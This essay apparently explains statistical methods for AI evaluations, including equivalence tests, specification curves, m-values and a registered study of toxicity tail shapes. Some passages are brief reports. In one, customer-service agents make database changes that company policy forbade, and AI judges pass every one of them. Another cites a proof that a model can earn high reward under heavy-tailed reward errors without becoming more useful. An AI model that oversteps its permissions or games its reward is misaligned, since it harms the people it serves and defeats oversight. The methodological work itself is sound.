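| GPT-3.5-turbo, risky | +8.2 (−5.9 to +22.2) | +9.5 | +7.0 | +6.1 |

Score matching gave a significant effect in all six, although its intervals are probably too narrow because they don't account for users who appear many times. So even the weak version of the rule would not accept any of these null results. With a margin of 3 points, the top three rows would pass an equivalence test on the main estimator alone. Only GPT-4.1-mini has all four estimates inside the margin, and it would pass the full rule only if the score-matching estimate is precise enough.

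An evaluator who includes a biased estimator on the list will fail to accept some true nulls, and the Llama-13b null may be one of them. There is a good case for leaving score matching off the list, but the evaluator has to make that case in the plan. Dropping it after seeing the −4.1 result would be p-hacking, even if the reason were sound. A critic could also abuse the rule by insisting on a noisy or biased estimator to block every null.

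Another weakness of the Llama-13b null result is that all four estimators used the same labels for which replies were refusals, and most of those labels came from one AI judge. When Kireyev relabelled the replies with a different judge, the main estimate moved from +0.3 to −2.4, with an interval from −3.9 to −0.8. Comparing estimators that differ only in their statistical adjustment won't reveal an error in the labels.

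### When estimators share an error

The main objection to the rule, and a serious one, is that every estimator may have the same fault. The guarantee requires at least one valid test. Without one, agreement doesn't support the null result, and more data makes a wrong pass more likely. Suppose an update makes a model 3 points worse and all the estimators understate the loss by 2.5 points. With a 2-point margin and a discordance rate of 12%, each test wrongly passes about 69% of the time with 2,570 questions and more than 99% of the time with 10,000.

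Kireyev acknowledges this risk. All four estimators assume that, once the content and riskiness of a request are known, nothing else influences both the refusal and the user's next move, so their agreement isn't evidence that this assumption holds. Kireyev therefore calculates how strong a hidden influence would have to be to overturn each result. In 6 of the 13 cases, it would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal. This calculation checks whether a finding of an effect is robust. Checking a null result would instead require calculating how strong a hidden influence would have to be to mask an effect as large as the margin.

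The four estimators in the last row of the table agree for a reason that has little to do with the model. All four estimates suggest that refusals from GPT-3.5-turbo make users more likely to continue. Kireyev traced this to users who kept resending the refused request. Of the messages after a refusal, 41% were empty. When Kireyev compared only requests from different users, the estimate fell to +1.9, with an interval from −3.5 to +7.3.

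AI judges are a more direct example of the problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with human labels of whether a model's outputs are harmful, after attacks designed to get around the model's safety training. On several kinds of request, the judges were nearly unanimous but disagreed with the humans. The paper also measures each judge's accuracy on the outputs that the other three all got wrong. If the judges' mistakes were unrelated, each judge should have been about as accurate on these outputs as on the others. But three of the judges were 51% to 59% accurate overall and 17% to 30% accurate on these outputs.

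The humans labelled only outputs that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful. Judges in general are likely to get such cases wrong, so the figures probably exaggerate how often judges err together in everyday use. They still show that three judges provide much less information than three independent opinions would.

Im's experiment helps to explain what kind of variety among estimators is useful. Agents handled 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop, and an AI judge read each transcript. When asked twice, the judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's scoring, which compares the final state of the database with the correct one, only 56.2% of the time. People also labelled whether the agent had handled the task correctly in 120 of the conversations. The benchmark's scoring matched their labels in an estimated 82%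 of cases, and the judge matched them in 58%.

In 11 of those 120 conversations, the agent made a change that company policy forbade. The judge passed all 11, and so did a second version of the judge with the policy document added to its input. A simple program caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a database change with whether one was made. If an update had made forbidden changes more common, equivalence tests based on the two judges might well have both shown no meaningful difference.

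A stronger judge model did better without the policy, passing 6 of the 11. With the policy, it passed none, but it also failed 40 of 55 conversations that the people had judged entirely correct.

The simple program also missed 29 of the 53 conversations in which people found that the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data, mostly because a change was expected but its content or timing was wrong. Im concludes that these evaluators measure different properties. Anyone who requires all of them to pass is therefore making a broader claim, that none of several things changed, and each test has to be valid for its part of that claim.

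### Choosing the estimators

Before finalizing a list of estimators, the evaluator can write down the assumptions each one relies on and check whether a single error could make them all wrong. Three AI judges with different prompts fail this check because one style of answer may mislead all three. Three regressions on the same labels also fail, since errors in the labels could affect every result.

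The company with the medicines assistant could measure the change in dangerous answers with an AI judge that reads only the answer, an AI judge from another developer that also has a reference answer written by a pharmacist, and pharmacists who grade answers without knowing which version produced them. These estimators differ in who judges and what information the judge has. A program that compares doses with an official list would be a useful extra check, but it covers only dosing errors, so it has a separate estimand. Two or three estimators are usually enough, because each additional one reduces power, and one that closely resembles another adds little protection.

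Each estimator also has to be able to detect a difference, because one that always returned zero would pass every equivalence test. In a follow-up experiment, Sion therefore required the probe to pass positive controls, tasks on which the information was known to be there. The first version of the probe identified a state on the chosen path only 40% of the time, below the required 80%, so Sion called its null result inconclusive. An improved version reached 89% on this control, and identified the continuation of the path not taken 52.1% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

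That is a better null result than the first one, but the interval ran from 48.0% to 55.7%, so a modest ability remains possible. A null result needs both a positive control, to check that the estimators can detect an effect, and an equivalence test, to check that any remaining effect is smaller than a pre-specified margin. The medicines company could create a positive control by adding enough dangerous answers to one copy of the old version's output to raise their rate by 2 percentage points, then checking that every estimator detects the increase.

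### What to report when they split

The evaluator accepts a null result only if every estimator supports it. A majority isn't enough, because the estimator that disagrees may be the only valid one. When the estimators disagree, the evaluator should report every estimate with its interval and verdict, then describe the kind of disagreement.

Suppose the company's margin is 2 points. The two AI judges grade 2,700 questions and estimate the change in dangerous answers at +0.1 points (90% interval −0.9 to +1.1) and +0.4 points (−0.6 to +1.4). The pharmacists grade only 400 of the questions and find +0.3 points (−2.3 to +2.9). The three estimates are close, but the pharmacists' test failed because 400 questions were too few to keep its interval within the margin. The company should call the result unresolved and register a larger round of grading on new questions.

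Suppose the pharmacists had graded all 2,700 questions and found +2.8 points, with an interval from +1.8 to +3.8. More data wouldn't resolve their disagreement with the judges. The company would have to read the answers they disagree on and find out whether the judges are missing a kind of danger or the pharmacists are applying a stricter standard. Until it knows, it should not tell users that the update made no difference, even though two of its three tests passed.

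The company can also report the tightest margin that all its estimators support, which is the largest of their individual tightest margins. In the unresolved case, this is 2.9 points, from the pharmacists. By the same proof, if at least one estimator is valid, this margin is smaller than the true size of the difference in at most 5% of evaluations. For Kireyev's Llama-13b null result, the main estimator supports a margin of about 1.6 points with the original refusal labels and about 3.7 points with the second judge's. Under both sets of labels, the null result therefore supports only the claim that the effect is smaller than about 3.7 points.

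## Comparing a reported result with all the defensible analyses

Requiring several estimators to agree protects against a bad choice only if the evaluator named them before seeing any results. Many published evaluations have no plan written in advance, and a reader may distrust the plan of one that does. If the evaluator has released the data, the reader can still run the other reasonable analyses and see where the reported result falls among them.

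Researchers must exclude, recode and transform raw data before they can analyse it. Different choices produce different datasets, which may give different results. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) proposed running the analysis on all of these datasets. They used a study of how fertility affects religiosity and political attitudes to show that analysing only one of them can mislead. Short et al. (2026) note in *Multicurious*, a guide to the method, that researchers can often defend their data-processing choices but rarely have a strong theoretical reason for them.

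Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) introduced a closely related method in *Specification curve analysis*. A specification is one complete set of analytic choices, and the curve plots the estimates from every specification in order of size.

### Building a specification curve

Suppose the company with the medicines assistant never registered its analysis, and a hospital has the question-by-question outputs. The hospital could build a curve like this:

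1. List the choices. An analyst could count refusals as not dangerous, drop them only for the version that refused, or drop the question for both versions. There are two AI judges, two ways to treat garbled responses, and two tests (McNemar's and a bootstrap over questions). That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 specifications.
2. Remove the combinations that make no sense. McNemar's test needs an answer from both versions to every question, so it doesn't fit with dropping refusals for one version only. This removes four specifications and leaves 20.
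3. Run all 20, including those that look unpromising.
4. Sort the estimates from lowest to highest and plot each with its interval. Below each estimate, mark the choices that produced it.
5. Find the choice that drives the result. If all the large improvements come from specifications that count refusals as not dangerous, the marks will show it. With a longer list, a regression of the estimates on the choices does the same job.

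Simonsohn and colleagues applied the method to three findings from two papers, one on discrimination against people with distinctively Black names and the other on hurricanes with female names. One finding was robust, one was weak and one was not robust at all.

They also proposed a joint test of whether the whole curve is inconsistent with no effect. The developers of one software package for these analyses long hesitated to add it because it was unclear when such a test is appropriate, as they explain in *Inference with specification curve analysis*. For example, if half the analyses on the list are poor, the result of a test on the whole list is hard to interpret.

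### Curves for AI systems

*One Model Many Scores* (2023) applied multiverse analysis to a model that predicts public health-care coverage. Changing only the evaluation method produced vastly different fairness scores, so a dishonest developer could make a discriminating model look fair without altering it. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) reanalysed a social-science study in 960 ways, some of which used language models to classify the data.

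*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is a registered safety evaluation that includes a specification curve. A scaffold is software that runs a model through a series of steps instead of sending it a single question. Gringras tested six models on four benchmarks, with and without three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 responses. The map-reduce scaffold, which splits a question into parts and has the model answer each one separately, lowered the share of safe responses by 7.3 points. The share fell by 0.8 points with ReAct, which lets the model reason and use simple tools in a loop, and by the same amount with the multi-agent scaffold, in which a second copy of the model criticises the first answer.

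The main curve had 18 specifications, one for each combination of three sets of benchmarks, three sets of models and two treatments of unreadable answers. Map-reduce significantly lowered the odds of a safe response in all 18, by 27% to 49%, so none of these choices could have hidden the effect.

The multi-agent scaffold had a significant effect in 15 of the 18 specifications and ReAct in 12. These counts don't show the direction of the effects, and at least two of ReAct's significant results were improvements. Gringras also found that both scaffolds' average effects were within a registered margin of 2 points. To check that claim, a reader would need to know how many specifications have a 90% interval inside the margin, which a count of significant results doesn't show.

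A second, exploratory curve had 384 specifications, varying nine choices on five models. The multi-agent scaffold significantly improved results in 74.2% of them, although the main analysis had found a small decrease. The main analysis averaged a loss of about 7.5 points on a social bias test with a gain of about 4 points on a truthfulness test, so the weight given to each benchmark can determine whether the overall effect is a gain or a loss. A developer could publish only the curve that supports its preferred conclusion and describe the result as robust.

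Choices left off the list can also affect the results. In the first version of the main curve, the standard errors did not account for the same questions recurring across models and scaffolds. Correcting this changed 13 of the 54 results from non-significant to significant.

Gringras also found a scoring bug by reading raw outputs from a side experiment with ready-made agent frameworks. The program that extracted answers treated the "I" in sentences such as "I can determine that..." as a choice of option I. Fixing the bug reduced the gap between two frameworks from 48 points to 15. A specification curve only reanalyses the scores that go into it, so it can't expose an error that affects every specification.

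### The m-value

A curve shows how widely results vary, and a reader may also want to know how unusual the reported one is. Miao and colleagues measure this with the m-value, short for "multiverse value". Let t₀ be the reported result, and let T be the result of a defensible analysis drawn at random, with the data held fixed. Then

m = 2 × the smaller of P(T ≤ t₀) and P(T ≥ t₀).

The doubling follows the usual convention for two-sided p-values. Suppose the company reports that dangerous answers fell by 3 points, and only 12 of 1,000 defensible analyses show a fall at least that large. The m-value is then 2 × 0.012 = 0.024. A company that picked its analysis at random from the 1,000 would get an m-value below 0.05 only 5% of the time.

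| | p-value | m-value |
|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | The analysis | The data |
| Allowed to vary | The data that might have turned up | The analysis a researcher might have chosen |
| Meaning of a small value | The result would be surprising if there were no effect | The result is unusual among defensible analyses |
| Main assumption | The statistical model is right | The sampled analyses represent what researchers could reasonably do |

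Someone who claims an effect wants a small p-value, but a small m-value is a warning sign. It can also show that a convenient null result is out of line with the other defensible analyses. If 980 of the 1,000 analyses show a rise in dangerous answers and the company reports one that shows no change, the m-value of the reported result is at most 0.04.

A large m-value means only that the result is typical. Miao and colleagues combine the m-value with the p-value to sort results into four categories, one of which is "no effect". A typical, non-significant result doesn't justify that label unless it also passes an equivalence test.

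### Agentic Bootstrap

People rarely record the analyses they try and discard, so estimating an m-value used to take a lot of work. Miao and colleagues' Agentic Bootstrap has AI agents produce the analyses instead. A language model writes personas that are for, against or neutral on the question, and several agents work under each persona. The system logs every analysis the agents run, whether or not they report it. A separate AI reviewer then removes analyses with major errors, and the rest form the reference set.

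On whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, 60 agents produced about 6,000 analyses, of which 4,392 passed the review. Of these, 71% gave a negative estimate. The median estimate was −0.0017, or 0.17 points less support for each percentage-point rise in the immigrant share. The analysts' choices largely determined whether an estimate was positive or negative. Given only the descriptions of one positive and one negative analysis, each picked at random, a program could identify which was which 92% of the time.

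The middle 95% of the estimates covered a range of 0.040, about 2.8 times the width of an average analysis's 95% confidence interval (0.014). The corresponding range of Z-statistics was −5.3 to 2.9, so a researcher could have defended a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. Some of this spread comes from differences in the estimand, since support for public health care differs from support for unemployment benefits. Some is sampling noise, because many analyses used only part of the data.

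Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for 897 analyses by 42 human teams. If the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the reference set, about 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant analyses, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. Miao and colleagues take this as a sign of substantial selective reporting.

There are other possible explanations. About a fifth of the human analyses used types of statistical model that the agents never tried. The comparison also used Z-statistics, which are too large when an analysis understates its standard error, for example by treating people in the same country as independent. An AI reviser had corrected such errors in the agents' analyses, but the human analyses were included as reported. Some of the extreme human results may therefore reflect understated standard errors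 rather than a search for a preferred result. The teams also contributed about 21 analyses each, so the 897 results are far from independent, and the very small p-values that Miao and colleagues report for the overall pattern overstate the evidence.

The reference set cost about $100, whereas the original study required dozens of research teams. The set can be reused for any other claim about the same question and data.

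### Repeating the search on data with no effect

Another way to judge a reported result is to treat the search that found it as a single procedure and see how often that procedure finds something as impressive when there is nothing to find. *p-hacking-skills*, a software package for research on p-hacking, automates this. It runs the search on the real data, repeats it on many copies from which it has removed any effect, and calculates

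corrected p = (1 + k) / (1 + N),

where N is the number of copies and k is the number on which the search did at least as well.

The package's main example is a simulated dataset in which the true effect is zero. Of 25,920 specifications, 1,268 (4.9%) were significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce. The smallest p-value was 0.001. When the package repeated the search on 200 null datasets, it found a p-value at least that small in about 64% of them, so the corrected p-value was 0.637. Repeating the search also accounts for the correlation between analyses of the same data, without having to estimate it.

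A search doesn't have to be exhaustive to mislead. The package also simulated three shorter searches, each of which stops as soon as it finds a significant result:

| Search | Analyses tried | Finds p < 0.05 when there is no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Start from the planned analysis and improve one choice at a time | 25 | 64% |
| Try analyses in random order, up to 60 | 29 | 68% |
| Keep small changes that help, and give up after 15 that don't | 17 | 49% |

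The package's developers checked the correction on ten new null datasets. The lowest uncorrected p-value was below 0.05 on eight of them, and the corrected one was below 0.05 on one. That is encouraging, but one in ten is compatible with a true error rate from 0.3% to 45%. When the data contained a real effect, the corrected test detected it 90% of the time.

When two models have answered the same questions, an evaluator can make null data by randomly swapping their answers on each question, or on each group of related questions. Swapping removes any systematic advantage from the null data, including one caused by a scoring rule that mishandles one model's dollar signs, so a small corrected p-value can still reflect bad scoring.

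When a developer reports that an update did no harm, the evaluator should instead add to the data a harm equal to the equivalence margin and see how often the search still finds a passing test.

The correction works only if the evaluator knows which analyses the developer tried. A developer who reports 20 analyses after trying 200 will get a corrected p-value that is too small. The m-value doesn't depend on the developer's account of the search, but it does depend on how the reference analyses were produced.

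### How the set of analyses decides the answer

Suppose a researcher reports a large positive effect. An effect at least that large appears in 0.5% of the analyses that use one measure and 8% of those that use another. If four-fifths of the reference set uses the first measure, the m-value is 0.04. If the two measures are equally common, it is 0.085. The data, the result and the list of acceptable methods are the same in both cases.

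Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the m-value depends on the agents, personas and prompts. When they rebuilt the reference set with a different agent, Codex, the two sets ranked the human analyses similarly (a correlation of 0.93). The two sets also agreed on whether an analysis had an m-value below 0.05 in 93% of cases. That agreement is weaker than it sounds, because they disagreed about roughly 63 analyses, and only about 121 had m-values below 0.05 under the first set.

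The review step also affects which analyses remain in the set. In an experiment by Bertran and colleagues, the auditor rejected 48% of one language model's analyses and 18% of another's, so the second model had more influence on the final set. They warn that AI analysts may share blind spots from their training and miss considerations that an expert in the field would raise. They argue that researchers should publish the exact prompts along with the code and data.

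A correct analysis can be an outlier. If most analysts underestimated the gradual price rise in Allen and Peterson's simulated hospitals, an analysis that handled it properly would get a small m-value, and the mistaken ones would look typical. Reviewing each analysis as pass or fail doesn't solve this problem, because the best analysis then counts the same as one that barely passes. A small m-value is a reason to examine why an analysis differs from the others, not evidence of misconduct.

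Finally, someone can choose which analyses to include to get the answer they want. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses*, a 2025 tutorial, warns that researchers can selectively add or leave out analyses, and recommends asking many people to contribute to the list. Adding near-duplicates can also distort the result. Suppose 18 analyses use an AI judge and show no harm, while six use pharmacists' grades and show harm, so a quarter of the analyses show harm. If the company runs each of the 18 with four nearly identical judge prompts, 72 analyses show no harm and six show harm, and the share showing harm falls to 8%. Simonsohn and colleagues guard against this by requiring specifications to be non-redundant, but someone still has to decide which ones are redundant.

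### Using these methods with a registered plan

A registered plan shows that the evaluator chose an analysis in advance, but that choice may have been odd. A specification curve shows how much the result depends on that choice. *p-hacking-skills* reports how many choices separate the planned analysis from the nearest significant one (three in its main example). The medicines company could similarly report the smallest change to its plan that would reverse its conclusion. A hospital will want to know if excluding refusals from the data makes the improvement disappear.

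The curve can't replace the plan because it doesn't provide a decision rule. The estimate was negative in 71% of the immigration analyses, but this doesn't mean the effect has a 71% chance of being negative, since a different mix of analyses would have given a different percentage. It is also unclear what share of favorable analyses should be enough to release an update. A registered test fixes the question and the standard of evidence in advance, and it has a known error rate if its assumptions hold.

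Someone who builds a multiverse after the results are in can also choose the list of analyses, the exclusions and the summary. An evaluator can remove much of that freedom by registering all three with the main analysis. Gringras registered a curve of roughly 1,000 to 2,000 specifications and lists the reduction to 18 main and 384 exploratory ones as a deviation. Without the registered figure, readers could not have known that the curve was smaller than planned. If nobody registered a list, the hospital could ask someone who hasn't seen the results to write one.

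## A registered protocol applied to toxicity scores

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, combined several of these defences to test whether language models that are equally toxic overall can still differ in how extreme their rare worst outputs get. The plan included equivalence tests, a minimum sample size, and a check that the result survives a small change in the analysis. It ruled out three results that a less careful analyst could have published. No pair of models met every requirement, but this null result is weaker evidence than it looks.

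### Why the shape of a tail matters

Most safety evaluations report an average, which reveals little about rare, severe outputs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if one query in a million leads to a harmful output, a model that answers a million queries a day will produce about one harmful output daily. Angell, Singhal and colleagues also sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The model complied with 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with ordinary random sampling, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

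An evaluator who can't run enough queries to see such outputs can extrapolate from the worst ones seen so far. Jones and colleagues did this by fitting a line to the ten riskiest queries in a small test. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

Such forecasts rely on an assumption about the shape of the tail, which is how quickly outputs become rarer as they become more severe. The usual model is the generalized Pareto distribution. Among scores above a high threshold, the share that exceed it by more than y is

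(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ, the tail index, sets the shape. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential decline. A positive ξ means a heavy tail, in which extreme scores are more common than that, and a negative ξ means that scores have an upper limit.

Small differences in ξ matter more farther above the threshold. With σ = 1, the share of these scores that exceed the threshold by more than 3 is 5.0% if ξ is 0 and 7.3% if ξ is 0.1. The share that exceed it by more than 10 is about 1 in 22,000 if ξ is 0 and about 1 in 1,000 if ξ is 0.1.

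The shape also matters in training. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if the errors in a reward signal are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an extremely high reward without becoming more useful, while staying very close to the original model. The usual penalty for moving away from the original therefore doesn't prevent this.

*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) compared models by tail value at risk, the average score in the worst part of the distribution, such as the worst tenth. This average measures the tail's magnitude but not its shape, so two models can match on it even if one produces many fairly toxic outputs and the other a few extreme ones. Zhou asked whether the shape parameter ξ adds information for models that already match in mean toxicity and tail magnitude.

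### Choosing where the tail begins

To estimate ξ, an analyst picks a threshold and fits the model to the scores above it. A threshold that is too high leaves few scores and a noisy estimate, while one that is too low includes ordinary scores that don't follow the tail's pattern. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) reviews more than 40 ways to pick the threshold.

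If the model holds above one threshold, it also holds above every higher one, with the same ξ. Analysts therefore often plot their estimates of ξ against the threshold and look for a flat stretch. Belzile and Davison warn that these plots are hard to read, partly because estimates at different thresholds use much of the same data.

The choice of threshold can reverse the conclusion about the tail. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (2023) reports that, for a well-known dataset from the River Nidd, low thresholds give a ξ of about 0.5, a very heavy tail, and high thresholds give about −0.5, a very short tail.

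Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, found a similar reversal when measuring the severity of language models' factual errors on a scale from 0 to 4. When each model had its own cut-off, larger models had heavier tails, with a correlation of −0.56 between model size and tail steepness. With a cut-off of 1.5 for every model, the correlation was +0.84, which suggests that larger models have lighter tails. Wang discloses the reversal and suggests that larger models make fewer small slips, but that a larger share of their errors are fabrications. That may be right, but an analyst could have supported either conclusion by reporting only one cut-off.

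### The gates and the sample size

Zhou tested four open models: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo, which has 12 billion parameters. Each model wrote one continuation for each of 30,000 text openings from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset. Detoxify, an automatic classifier, then estimated the probability that each continuation was toxic.

A pair of models had to pass five gates before its difference in ξ could count, and then meet two criteria:

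| Requirement | Registered number |
|---|---|
| Gate 1: equivalent means | 95% interval for the difference lies within ±0.10 |
| Gate 2: equivalent tail magnitude | 95% interval for the difference in the worst tenth's average lies within ±0.20 |
| Gate 3: enough extreme cases | At least 500 scores above the threshold for each model |
| Gate 4: adequate fit | The Anderson–Darling test, which checks the fit of the Pareto model, gives p above 0.05 for both models |
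| Gate 5: stability | Moving the threshold by 2 percentiles either way changes ξ by less than 0.05, for both models |
| Criterion 1: clear separation | The 95% intervals for the two models' ξ don't overlap |
| Criterion 2: large enough effect | The two estimates of ξ differ by more than 0.10 |

The main threshold was the 95th percentile of each model's scores, with the 96th to 99th as a robustness check. If no pair met every requirement, the plan was to drop the hypothesis, a verdict that Zhou calls "KILL".

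The first two gates are equivalence tests, but a model passes the fit gate whenever the test finds no significant fault, which is more likely with little data.

Zhou also gives a formula for the number of extreme cases, meaning scores above the threshold, that each model needs:

n = 2 × (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² × (1 + ξ)² / Δ²,

where Δ is the smallest difference in ξ worth detecting. The (1 + ξ)² is there because the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ) / √n. For a difference of 0.10, a 5% significance level, 80% power and a ξ near zero,

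n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.10² ≈ 1,570.

Only 5% of scores lie above the 95th percentile, so collecting 1,570 extreme cases takes about 31,400 prompts. The study's 30,000 prompts give 1,500, just short of the target. Detecting a difference of 0.05 would require about 125,600 prompts per model. The sample-size gate requires only 500 extreme cases, which by the same formula is enough to detect a difference of about 0.18.

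### A pilot effect that disappeared

The first false positive came when Zhou tested a side question, whether adding random noise to Qwen's internal representation of each prompt changed the tail of its toxicity scores. A pilot used 2,000 prompts at each noise level, which left 100 extreme cases. ξ was 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with moderate noise. The difference of 0.28 was nearly three times the minimum of 0.10, and all four noise levels easily passed the fit test, with p-values from 0.61 to 0.86.

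The pilot failed the sample-size gate. With 30,000 prompts, the two estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009. The pilot was so misleading because, with 100 extreme cases and a ξ of about 0.8, the formula gives a standard error for the difference of 1.8 × √(2/100), or about 0.25, so chance alone could easily produce a difference of 0.28.

The pilot's two intervals for ξ overlapped widely, so the pilot would also have failed the separation criterion. It would mainly have misled someone who looked only at the estimates and the fit test.

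Zhou later abandoned the scale that produced the figure of 0.009. On the new scale, the difference was 0.079 at the 97th percentile and 0.036 at the 98th, both still below the minimum.

### A heavy tail that depended on the scale

Toxicity scores are probabilities, so their tails can't extend past 1. In the main runs, however, ξ at the 95th percentile was between 0.91 and 1.21 for all four models, which would mean very heavy tails. Three of the four models failed the fit test, and at the 99th percentile, Mistral-Nemo's ξ was −1.01 instead of 1.21.

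Many of the highest toxicity scores were close to the maximum of 1. About 14% of Mistral-Nemo's scores above its 99th percentile were over 0.9. Detoxify gave a violent threat in a story, a football fan's rant and a heated argument between passengers almost the same score, just over 0.995, so the scores can't be used to tell which of the three is worst.

Zhou therefore converted each probability s to its logit, log(s / (1 − s)), which has no upper limit. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9. On this scale, all four models passed the fit test at the 99th percentile, and ξ ranged from −0.18 to about 0, so the tails were no longer heavy.

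The upper limit on the scores, to which Zhou attributes the heavy tails, explains only part of the pattern. By Zhou's mathematical argument, scores that pile up at a limit push ξ towards −1, as happened with Mistral-Nemo at the 99th percentile. The positive ξ values at the 95th percentile probably have a different cause. Most scores were tiny, averaging about 0.003, and a small probability is almost equal to e raised to the power of its logit. An exponential tail in the logits therefore looks like a heavy tail in the probabilities until the scores get close to 1.

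The shape of a tail depends on the scale of measurement, and neither scale is the only correct one. Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan (2010), in *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling*, estimated a ξ of −0.12 for the height of North Sea waves and +0.11 for the square of the height, which determines the force on an oil platform. Logits are sensible for toxicity scores, but an evaluator needs to choose the scale before seeing which one gives a heavy tail.

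The better fit on the logit scale may also be partly due to having less data. The 99th percentile was the only threshold where all four models passed, and only 300 extreme cases lie above it, compared with about 1,500 above the 95th. The evidence for the new scale is clearest for Mistral-Nemo, whose p-value at the 99th percentile rose from 0.002 to 0.25 when only the scale changed.

### One threshold out of five

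Zhou then compared all six pairs of models at five thresholds on the logit scale. At the 97th percentile, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B passed the first four gates and met both criteria, with a difference in ξ of 0.139. No pair met all of these conditions at the other four thresholds. An analyst who reported only the 97th percentile could have claimed that equally toxic models have different tails.

This result failed the stability gate. Qwen's ξ was 0.008 at the 97th percentile, and Zhou reports that it differed from this by more than 0.05 at both the 95th and the 99th. But Zhou's table gives −0.004 at the 99th, a change of only 0.012. Llama-3.1-8B also changed little, from about −0.13 to −0.10. If the table is right, the pair must have failed at the 95th percentile, where the paper gives no estimates.

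That would be a weaker reason to reject the result. If the model holds above the 97th percentile, ξ should stay the same at higher thresholds, but it may well differ at lower ones. A change between the 95th and 97th percentiles could mean that the 95th is too low a threshold.

The gate also seems too strict for this amount of data. Belzile and Davison describe a way to calculate how much estimates at two thresholds should differ by chance. By that calculation, with 30,000 outputs and a threshold at the 97th percentile, a model with a perfectly stable tail would fail the gate about 30% of the time, and both models in a pair would pass only about half the time. The gate cannot be applied in full at the 98th and 99th percentiles because there are no scores above the 100th percentile.

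The plan's rule of treating a result from one threshold out of five with suspicion was sound. But nobody knows the true shapes, so it isn't certain that the result was a false positive. The same two models also differed by 0.095 in the same direction at the 99th percentile.

### What the verdict rests on

Zhou had planned to report the 95th percentile on the probability scale but based the final verdict on the 99th percentile on the logit scale. Zhou discloses both deviations and calls the choice of threshold post hoc. It is less clear when Zhou set the margins for the first two gates. Zhou lists them as logit margins fixed before the main runs, but switched to logits because of the problem found in those runs. Zhou cites no registry entry or hash that would settle the order of events. Halving or doubling both margins did not change the verdict.

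None of the six pairs met every requirement. The three pairs that included Mistral-Nemo were not comparable, because its mean toxicity and tail magnitude differed from the other models' by a factor of 2.3 to 2.8. Two other pairs had equivalent means, but their intervals for tail magnitude extended past the margin. Only Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B passed both equivalence tests, but their difference of 0.095 was just under the minimum of 0.10, and their intervals overlapped.

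Zhou simulated pairs of datasets with known values of ξ, 80 pairs for each setting, to check how often the two criteria detect a real difference. When there was no difference, at most 4% of pairs met both criteria. When the true difference was 0.15, 79% met both with 1,000 extreme cases per model and 90% with 1,500. When it was exactly 0.10, about 46% met both at the planned sample size. More data would hardly help in that case, because about half of the estimates would still fall below 0.10.

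Even 46% is too high for the final comparison, which had about 300 extreme cases per model. The plan required at least 500, so no pair should have qualified at the 99th percentile. The standard-error formula implies that with 300 cases, a true difference of 0.10 would meet both criteria only about 6% of the time. Moving the threshold from the 95th to the 99th percentile made a null result much more likely.

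Zhou argues that the negative verdict is conservative because each deviation pushed the result towards the null. But the verdict is a null result, so these deviations made it easier to reach.

Zhou also considers the verdict stronger than an ordinary non-significant result because the plan requires enough data to detect a difference. This resembles the power approach that Schuirmann criticised, and the final comparison had too little data to meet that requirement. Elsewhere Zhou describes the verdict more carefully, as a failure to detect an effect of at least 0.10 in the only comparable pair, and says it does not rule out an effect.

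A second score for the same outputs measured how unlikely each continuation was according to a Qwen model. It didn't help answer the question, since every model failed the fit test. This was apparently because the most extreme outputs mixed very different kinds of text, such as stray JavaScript and formatting instructions.

The full protocol has not yet accepted a true difference in real data. The simulations tested only the two criteria, on data that fit the Pareto model by design, so they don't show how often the five gates would block a real effect.

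### What a claim of no difference would need

Combining the intervals for Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B gives a 95% interval of about −0.06 to +0.25 for their difference. The smallest equivalence margin these data support is about 0.23, more than twice the smallest difference that Zhou considered worth reporting. To claim that the two tails have the same shape, the study would have needed an equivalence test on ξ itself, with a registered margin, scale and threshold.

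With a margin of 0.10, 80% power and no true difference, each model would need

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.10² ≈ 1,710

extreme cases. This takes about 34,000 prompts at the 95th percentile and 171,000 at the 99th. If the true difference were 0.05, it would take nearly 500,000 prompts at the 99th. The evaluator could generate several continuations of each prompt, but would then have to resample whole prompts.

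A margin of 0.10 may also be too wide. In the earlier example, a difference of 0.10 in ξ made an excess of 10 about 20 times as common. The right margin therefore depends on how far beyond the observed scores the evaluator wants to extrapolate.

The evaluator should also name several thresholds in advance and require the equivalence test to pass at each one, as in the agreement rule. As a positive control, the evaluator could replace the extreme scores in a copy of one model's data with scores from a tail whose ξ is higher by the margin, then check that the analysis detects the change.

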